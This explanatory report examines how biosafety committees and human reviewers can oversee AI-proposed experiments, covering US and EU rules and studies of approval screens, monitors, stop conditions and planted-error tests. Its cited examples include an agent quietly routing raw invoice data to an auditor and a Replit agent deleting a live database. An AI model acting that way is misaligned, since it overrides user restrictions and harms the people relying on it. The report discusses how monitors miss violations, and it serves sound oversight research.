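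Expertise is the part of review most at risk. Committees depend on biosafety staff to tell them about a laboratory's risks, and Gillum and Vogel (2022) describe these posts as hard to fill, often badly paid, and ineligible for support from federal research grants. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, a 2026 white paper, finds from surveys and interviews that US biosafety practice still depends heavily on what each institution can afford. A university with few specialists may struggle to review an AI-proposed experiment that combines an unusual organism with a technique from another field. Adelman found a reader elsewhere, which works for an occasional plan but is harder if many plans need one.

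Adelman's committee judged the scientist as well as the plan, and a competent written plan used to be some evidence of a competent scientist. AI also takes away that evidence. Hosseini and colleagues point out that it can help a novice draft an application to modify a microbe, even if the novice lacks the experience to recognise whether the result would be dangerous. The committee then has to find out separately how much the applicant understands, perhaps by asking questions in person.

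GAO's investigators had to lie to get their gel approved, but an honest scientist who uses AI could submit false information without knowing it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that in applications to study people, an AI system may cite studies that do not exist or play down a drug's risks. A board that trusts what applicants write, as Coast did, can therefore be misled by people who do not intend to deceive it.

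The effect on workload is less certain. Reviewers were short of time long before AI. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* warned in 1996 that time and resource pressures were weakening oversight, and Kutz recalls that some boards in that period spent only one or two minutes on each review. But volume alone does not explain weak review. The Medical College of Wisconsin's 222 plans come to about five a month. At the length Adelman describes, that would be 250 to 500 pages a month, which is a burden for members with other jobs but not an impossible one.

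If AI helps more scientists write more applications, that burden will grow. But an autonomous laboratory might add little to it, because a committee usually approves a project and not each experiment. One approval could cover thousands of AI-designed experiments that use the same organism at the same level of containment. The committee's members would then know much less about what their approval allowed.

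AI proposals leave conflicts of interest mostly as they are. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long criticised US biosafety policy, says the system has a built-in conflict because each institution judges its own research. A newer concern is that institutions can hire a company to run a committee for them. By 2022, Undark found, three companies ran more than 1,000 biosafety committees between them, and one aimed to review proposals within six business days. A company that often said no could lose customers. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, one of the three, replied that the committee's decisions do not affect what anyone is paid and that rubber-stamping would damage the company's reputation. GAO's test gives Eisenman some support, since all three boards were commercial and two of them refused. (Eisenman is also one of the researchers behind the paper by Hosseini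 and colleagues.)

The lack of audits has nothing to do with AI either. In 2005 an NIH official told Field that the agency's relationship with the committees rested largely on trust, and that the agency planned to begin site visits soon. In 2022 Tucker said that auditing was not NIH's role as a funder. AI could make audits somewhat easier, because software that designs an experiment can keep a complete record of what it proposed and when, and an auditor could compare that record with what the committee approved.

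### Does a committee have to know that AI designed the work?

No US rule for these committees appears to require scientists to disclose their use of AI. NIH (2025) publishes a template for biosafety committees' minutes that has places for the organism, the genetic changes, the risks, the staff's training, members' conflicts of interest and the vote, but none for AI. Hosseini and colleagues found that government agencies, professional organisations and universities provide minimal guidance on AI in applications. They want more guidance and argue that people must always make the final decision.

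Whether an experiment goes before a biosafety committee depends on the material it uses and the source of the institution's money. Hosseini and colleagues note that the committees' oversight already covers AI-controlled laboratory robots. The table shows how this applies to different AI-proposed experiments.

| AI-proposed experiment | Would a US biosafety committee have to approve it? |
|---|---|
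| Modifying a virus at a university with NIH funding | Yes |
| The same work at a company with no NIH funding | Not under NIH's rules, but some cities require it |
| A new chemical reaction or material, with no biological agent | No |
| Designing a virus on a computer, without making it | No |

Boston and Cambridge, in Massachusetts, are the best-known exceptions in the second row. Both cities require anyone who does recombinant DNA research to have a biosafety committee, whoever pays for the research. Ginkgo's robotic laboratory is in Boston, so any recombinant DNA research there needs a committee. The A-Lab's furnace work and Molecule.one's copper reactions belong in the third row.

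Who designed an experiment may not matter much when a committee decides on containment. A modified influenza virus is equally dangerous whether a person or GPT-5 thought of it, and a committee that assesses the virus properly will choose the right containment level either way. Disclosing that an AI system designed the experiment would help more with the committee's other work. Members could ask the applicant to explain the design without the system's help, check that the cited studies exist, and find out whether the system will keep changing the experiment after they approve it.

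Disclosure would also create a record of which experiments AI proposed, and without one nobody can later work out whether those experiments go wrong more often. But committees would soon learn very little from a yes-or-no question, because a scientist who used a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph and one whose robots choose the next experiment overnight would both tick yes. It would be more useful to ask which decisions the AI system made and whether it can make more later.

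### What NIH has changed and what it proposes

The rule that Hammond tried to enforce by fax is now much stronger. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, institutions must post the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website. They must do so as soon as the committee has approved the minutes and the institution has made any permitted redactions, and must keep them there for at least five years. Committees cannot vote by email, and institutions may not redact the names of members or lead scientists.

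Outsiders can now count how often a committee attached conditions or postponed a decision, and can see whether its members discussed the risks. This is much more informative than approval letters alone. The records still don't show how often committees catch real problems. NIH doesn't prescribe how detailed minutes must be, and a committee could fill in every heading of NIH's template after a very quick discussion.

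NIH has also begun a larger reform. In August 2026 it released a draft policy to replace its guidelines, and it took comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a slide deck from February, scheduled the final version for the autumn, but NIH does not appear to have published it by early December. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still lists the existing guidelines, and committees still work under them.

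The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend review from engineered genetic material to biohazards generally, including natural pathogens that infect people. It mentions AI once, in its definition of a "novel agent or organism", which could include one produced by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If such an organism has no recommended containment level, NIH would have to set one before the committee could approve the work. An AI-designed organism could therefore get an extra federal review, but only because it was new.

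Several other changes in the draft would matter for autonomous laboratories, though it does not mention such laboratories. Committees may not currently delegate their reviews, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules. Under the draft, a single member could approve many kinds of lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, but would have to report the approval to the full committee afterward. The surveys of the 2000s counted approvals without the full committee as violations, so the draft would permit some of what the surveyed committees were doing.

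That is sensible if it leaves more time for dangerous work. But one member could also approve minor amendments to research that the committee had already passed. An AI system that adjusts its experiment after every round would tend to produce this kind of request. If 30 small changes came in over a year, one person might approve each of them without anyone considering how far the experiment had moved from what the committee had passed. As protection, the draft would require a new review of changes that could affect the original safety assessment, although someone has to recognise them first, and every approval would expire after three years at most.

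The draft would also require each institution to give NIH a written assurance, subject to NIH's approval, that it follows the policy. HHS approved GAO's fake device company under a similar system without checking the facts. NIH would at least ask for links to the institution's procedures, minutes and incident reports, which are harder to fake than a signed assurance. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records that the advocacy group Biosafety Now asked for biosafety committees to get resources similar to those of other review bodies, and for NIH's policy to become law. The draft cannot easily provide these things.

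### Federal rules on dangerous biology

The most dangerous biological experiments come under a separate and stricter rule. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could cause serious harm to society. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal might qualify. If it might, an independent body must review it before it can receive funding.

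This policy covers any proposal that includes plans to make a dangerous agent derived from computational research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban AI from hazardous projects but sets up a government group to monitor developments.

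Unlike NIH's system for biosafety committees, the policy provides for audits. Each year the independent body may randomly check up to 25% of scientists' statements that their work is *not* of concern. This is the right group to sample because it would include any dangerous experiment that nobody flagged. Even at the maximum rate, a false statement would have a three in four chance of not being checked, but the penalties are heavy. An institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

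A scientist must also keep checking funded research as it proceeds, stop immediately if it may have become the kind of dangerous research the policy bans, and report it within 24 hours. This duty is hard to meet in a laboratory where an AI system chooses the next experiment overnight. The scientist could meet it only by limiting in advance what the system may choose or by making it wait for a person, and the policy lets the laboratory decide which.

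Much of this was still unfinished in late 2026. Agencies and institutions had until mid-January 2027 to implement most of it, and NIH was keeping potentially dangerous research of this kind on hold in the meantime.

Another rule applies to what laboratories buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to order synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen both the customer and the sequence. This screening doesn't depend on how carefully a committee reviewed the experiment. Its weakness is that AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening tools don't detect, a possibility the research service attributes to NIST, the US standards agency.

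According to the same briefing, the United States has no single law on biosafety, and enforceable penalties apply mainly to a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. Most of the rules above are conditions of federal funding, so a company that pays for its own AI-proposed experiments does not have to follow many of them.

### The EU's exemption for research, and GovAI's proposals

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Under the article, the people in charge should also remain aware of automation bias. The article addresses the risk of perfunctory approval more directly than anything in NIH's rules.

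But the Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This would exempt an AI system built only to run a university's autonomous laboratory, but not a general-purpose model such as GPT-5, which people also use for other things. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, however, and the Act's list of high-risk uses concentrates on areas such as hiring, education and policing, and does not include proposing experiments. Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, suggest treating AI systems for biological design as high-risk under the Act, with independent oversight for sensitive uses.

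They focus mainly on Africa, where they find that the problem begins earlier. The continent's biosafety bodies train and certify people in physical containment, but offer no certified training in examining biological designs generated by AI. Requiring expert review of such designs would achieve little there until people were trained to do it.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, has proposed measures aimed more directly at laboratories. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that governments have concentrated on people who might misuse AI deliberately and have paid too little attention to accidents. It expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and to bring in more people with little safety training, including hobbyists and laboratories with few resources. Its four priorities are proposals and bind nobody:

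- People would need a biosafety certificate or assurance to use AI models with sufficiently risky biological abilities.
- A central register would collect accidents and near misses, including those in AI-assisted work.
- Insurers, funders and investors would take biosafety standards into account.
- Self-driving laboratories would get standards for physical containment, including conditions under which an experiment must halt for review.

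Of these, only the certificate could reach a hobbyist with no committee, grant or insurer, because it would depend on access to the AI model. It would need better checks than HHS made on GAO's fake device company. The register looks easier to start, because NIH's draft already includes a national centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses. Adding a question to those reports about what AI had decided would give committees their first real evidence on whether AI-proposed experiments need a different kind of review.

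## Can review be designed to keep working?

Virginia Tech's committee recovered after its chair found outside readers, assigned every plan to someone and began rejecting some. Designers of AI tools have proposed other ways to compensate for reviewers' lack of knowledge, attention or authority. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on people who approve AI-proposed experiments. The evidence comes from medicine, office work and software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. A remedy that fails in such a task will probably also fail in a busy laboratory, but success in the task doesn't show that it would keep working there.

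### Sending fewer proposals to people

The obvious remedy for overloaded reviewers is to let software pass proposals that fall within pre-approved limits, so that people read only the rest. Suppose an AI system makes 5,000 proposals a month. Reading them all at 45 minutes each would take 3,750 hours, the work of about 25 full-time reviewers. If 96% fall within the limits, reading the remaining 200 would take 150 hours, the work of about one full-time reviewer.

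Sorting also makes flaws more common in what the reviewer reads. If 20 of the 5,000 proposals are hazardous and all 20 go to the reviewer, they make up 10% of the queue instead of 0.4%. That should help, because people are more likely to miss a flaw when flaws are rare.

But the share of hazardous proposals that the laboratory stops is the share it sorts correctly multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops, assumed to be 80% in the table.

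| Hazardous proposals that reach the reviewer (of 20) | Stopped | Hazardous experiments that run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 17 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

If the software misclassifies three hazardous proposals as routine, all three experiments would run even with a perfect reviewer. Spot checks are a poor way to find them. Reading 100 of the 4,800 routine proposals would take another 75 hours and have only about a 6% chance of finding any of them.

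The last row of the table is plausible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a tool that writes safety rules automatically and missed 29% of the rules it should have written. A missing rule differs from a misplaced proposal, but it can also let hazardous work pass as routine.

Limits also tend to widen. Wang and colleagues examined 21 AI agent products in April 2026 and found none that adjusted its approval requests to the risk of each action, though Anthropic made its classifier the default four months later. Many users instead had an "always allow" button, which grants permissions that never expire. The researchers trace one accident in July 2025, when an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, to permissions too broad for its development task. A laboratory's limits could widen in the same way if it added one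 reasonable exception at a time. Making permissions expire unless someone renews them would counter this, but renewals would take up some of the hours that sorting saves.

The 96% in the example is an assumption, and a real system might do much worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems with almost identical accuracy. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second gave better signals about which of its results to doubt. With 5,000 proposals a month, that difference would mean 480 more reviews and 360 more hours of work, or more than two extra reviewers.

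### Approving a whole plan

Some flaws do not show up in any single step. A confounded experiment, for example, may use only permitted ingredients and temperatures. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in office work. A user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

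Reviewing a whole plan makes such connections easier to see and replaces dozens of small decisions with one. But a plan takes longer to read than a command, and people can accept it just as uncritically. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, but that does not show that they reject the flawed ones.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people think harder about plans. In the online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

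People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered what-if questions accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the people who got no questions. Participants also rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a laboratory should not choose a remedy by asking reviewers which one they like.

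A further analysis, which adjusted for people's traits and the tasks, is hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards. It found that questions about assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions, but it also reversed the order of all four groups and found the flawed tasks easier instead of harder. If the coding was backwards, the questions about assumptions did help.

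How a plan is summarised matters too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people judge whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly after searching the web. Participants caught the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most when shown a summary of the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

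The researchers then built a new display that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a review screen by how quickly or confidently people use it.

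### Consequences instead of commands

A reviewer may also miss a flaw because the approval screen describes an action without explaining what it will do. Hossain and colleagues published a test of four approval screens in November 2026. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, assigned 20 to each screen, and had each person make 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

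| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

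The last screen showed reviewers, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rule. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the log. But the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the study does not establish that organizing the facts this way helps.

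Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the log instead of the short description, while the median decision took more than twice as long. The hardest cases were violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens. They might do worse in a laboratory, where far fewer than half of the proposals are bad.

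A screen like this could have exposed the worst plate at Ginkgo. It could have displayed "No well contains the building blocks of nucleic acids," which is much easier to react to than a list of volumes. Software could derive that statement from the design file, but it might state a consequence wrongly and mislead a reviewer who trusts it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

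### Writing down a prediction first

Another way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's reasoning, as the dermatology doctors did.

Measures that force people to think have had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI but did not eliminate it. Explanations did not reduce it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

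In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the order directly by randomizing 70 doctors to diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an AI system's opinion. Doctors who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better.

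This result is disappointing for the remedy, but the trial did not test whether judging first helps when the AI's advice is wrong. Judging first is supposed to help mainly in that case, and it is the case a laboratory most needs to know about. The AI system scored 87% by itself, so following it was usually wise, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. Even when the advice is wrong, judging first does not always help. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some doctors who had already recorded a correct diagnosis switched to a wrong one that the AI suggested.

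The AI system should not be given the reviewer's answer too early, because it may repeat the reviewer's mistake and the reviewer may take that for confirmation. Everett and colleagues found signs that their system relied on the doctor's answer, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that sharing a doctor's reasoning with an AI can make its advice better or worse.

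Reviewers could read the research question, list the controls and comparisons a sound experiment would need, and then check the AI's design against that list. This might take ten minutes per proposal, which is reasonable for 200 proposals a month but not for 5,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to fill in written fields like this list with meaningless text. Predicting the experiment's result would be a poor exercise for most reviewers, since scientists in the SciPredict study got only about 20% of results right.

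### Locking the plan and stopping the run

Software can keep a plan from being altered after approval by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The robots then accept only a file with the same code. Hossain and colleagues' design also ties each approval to the exact action and checks again if its details change.

A lock gives the reviewer's refusal some force, but it does not make an approved plan any better, and nobody seems to have measured how many errors it prevents. It also hinders experiments designed to adapt. Under a strict lock, someone would have had to approve the higher copper levels that worked best at Molecule.one.

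*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. This draft standard describes when a bank can rely on an AI agent, and separates changes that cancel earlier assurances from those that need some retesting and those that have no effect. In a laboratory, switching to a new organism might cancel an approval, while changing the temperature within the approved range would not.

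Anyone who wants to check afterward whether a run followed its plan needs a detailed record. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 AI research systems they examined released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices.)

Stop conditions address problems that no one reading the plan could have foreseen. In Hossain and colleagues' computer tests, software that blocked suspicious actions cut the number of runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The drop in unsafe runs is a much larger effect than the approval screens had, although the researchers designed the attacks themselves. When part of the activity record was missing, as could happen in a laboratory with a faulty sensor,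 the software detected only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, and agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

Stopping works less well when it has to wait for a person. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. An overheating reaction could become dangerous sooner. They also calculate that a burst of 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's normal pace of about 50 human reviews a week, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

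Hsu and colleagues suggest that a system able to put itself into a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. For a chemical reaction, switching everything off may not be the safe state, because cutting the power could also stop the cooling.

### Giving the reviewer an AI critic

An AI critic could make up for some of the knowledge and time that a reviewer lacks. It could search the literature, check the arithmetic and list possible flaws, leaving the person to decide. AI reviewers of finished papers make many correct and significant criticisms, but a laboratory needs to know whether a person makes better decisions with their help.

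Everett and colleagues' trial gives some support. The doctors who judged first received a critique comparing their answer with the AI's. Afterward, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the doctors with AI did no better overall than the AI alone, and *AI Consilium* describes the same pattern in an earlier trial on managing patients' care. If that held for experiments, it would be stronger evidence for using an AI critic than for using a human reviewer. An AI critic in the laboratory would also often miss the same problems as the system that wrote the plan.

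The wording of the criticism may matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI system recommended what to do, participants chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. A laboratory critic might therefore do less harm by writing "persulfate can react with this solvent" than "reject this plan".

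A person also has to be able to check the criticism with little effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A critic would meet that condition by pointing to the faulty line of code, but not by adding three pages of general concerns.

Nobody yet knows how well this would work for judging research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of whether reviewers catch an AI assistant's errors or pass them on. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* tried software that directs people to the AI-written papers that most need a closer look. Among 103 papers, those with low scores more often had weak comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical checking. But the scores came from an automated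 reviewer, and the case study did not measure whether people found more flaws when they used the software.

### Signs of a careless reviewer

Whatever design a laboratory chooses, it needs a way to notice when review has become perfunctory. Hsu and colleagues propose four measures.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the plan | A plan can sit open while the reviewer does something else |
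| Edit rate | Whether reviewers engage with the details | Trivial edits count, and a sound plan may need none |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers who never refuse anything | It depends on how many proposals are bad |
| Habituation tests | The share of deliberately wrong proposals that reviewers catch | The test proposals may be few or easy to recognise |

Their draft uses these measures to classify agents. If the records show reflexive approval, it puts the agent in the category for systems that work alone and ask for help, even if the software requires a person to approve every important action. By that logic, a laboratory where reviewers click through everything could not call its process human-in-the-loop review. This would give managers a reason to care about reviewers' attention, although the draft proposes the measures without testing them.

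The rejection rate is especially hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped looking as closely. Patients' death rate did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but the death rate is too crude a measure to rule out an increase in missed errors.

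Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable sign that review is working. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs with no visible sign of failure. When they missed the faults, they were often still very confident, partly because they had run generic checks that could not have exposed those faults. A laboratory might learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how sure they are.

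### Planted-error tests

Many airports already use habituation tests, a form of planted-error test. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an examination before they return to work.

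Pistillo and colleagues point out that US clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results are known only to the tester. They want AI companies to give staff deliberately flawed AI proposals and report how many the staff override. AI companies have tested their monitoring software this way, but none has published a comparable test of the people who review what the software flags.

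A laboratory could run such a test in five steps:

1. Take a sound proposal and add one flaw, such as a wrong unit, a missing control or an incompatible solvent.
2. Ask independent specialists to confirm that the flaw is real and serious.
3. Put the proposal in the normal queue, with a software block that keeps it from running whatever the reviewer decides.
4. Record the decision and tell the reviewer that it was a test.
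5. Calculate the hit rate for each type of flaw, and the false alarm rate on proposals that the specialists judged sound.

*Tampered ML* (2026) shows how to make the test material for computing research. It adds a realistic flaw to an experiment from a published paper. Human reviewers then compare the two versions and judge whether the flaw is fair and consequential. The project uses the results to test AI models, but a laboratory could use the same method to test its staff.

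Planting errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials that always contained one of these letters raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials, from 68% to 76% in one experiment, without a significant rise in false alarms, apparently because the rare letters seemed more common. The paper also lists remedies that had failed in earlier studies, including a forced delay before answering, so making reviewers wait 30 seconds probably would not overcome the effects of rarity.

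However, planting only one letter did not help the students find another. If a laboratory planted only unit errors, its reviewers might become good at spotting those and still miss confounded designs. Also, Becker and colleagues studied visual search, which is much simpler than judging an experiment.

Reviewers may recognise the tests too. Screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study judged that 34% of the planted images had visible faults or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when the threat was added to a bag. If reviewers can recognise the planted proposals, their hit rate will look better than it is.

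A small test can identify only very poor reviewers. A reviewer who stops 4 of 30 planted flaws has a hit rate of 13%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) is roughly 4% to 31%. That is enough to show that the reviewer misses most flaws, but not that a colleague who stops 8 of 30 is better, because the colleague's interval, about 12% to 46%, overlaps the first.

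To estimate a hit rate $H$ to within a margin $d$, a laboratory needs approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,H(1-H)}{d^2}$$

planted flaws. For a hit rate near 13% and a margin of five percentage points, that is almost 180. The reviewer in the staffing example could take ten planted proposals a month at a cost of 7.5 hours. It would take three months to collect 30 results and a year and a half to collect 180. A laboratory with several reviewers could pool their results and get an answer sooner, but it would not learn which of them needed help.

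Planting flaws could also test the prediction that review gets worse over time. A laboratory would need to plant about 95 flaws at the start and another 95 a year later to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share that reviewers catch.

Planting the flaws before the sorting step would test the whole process, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend for AI companies. In the staffing example, a test of the reviewer alone would never reveal the three hazardous proposals that the software classed as routine. Testing the software separately takes no reviewer time, so a laboratory could run hundreds of planted hazards through it before relying on it for the other 4,800 proposals.
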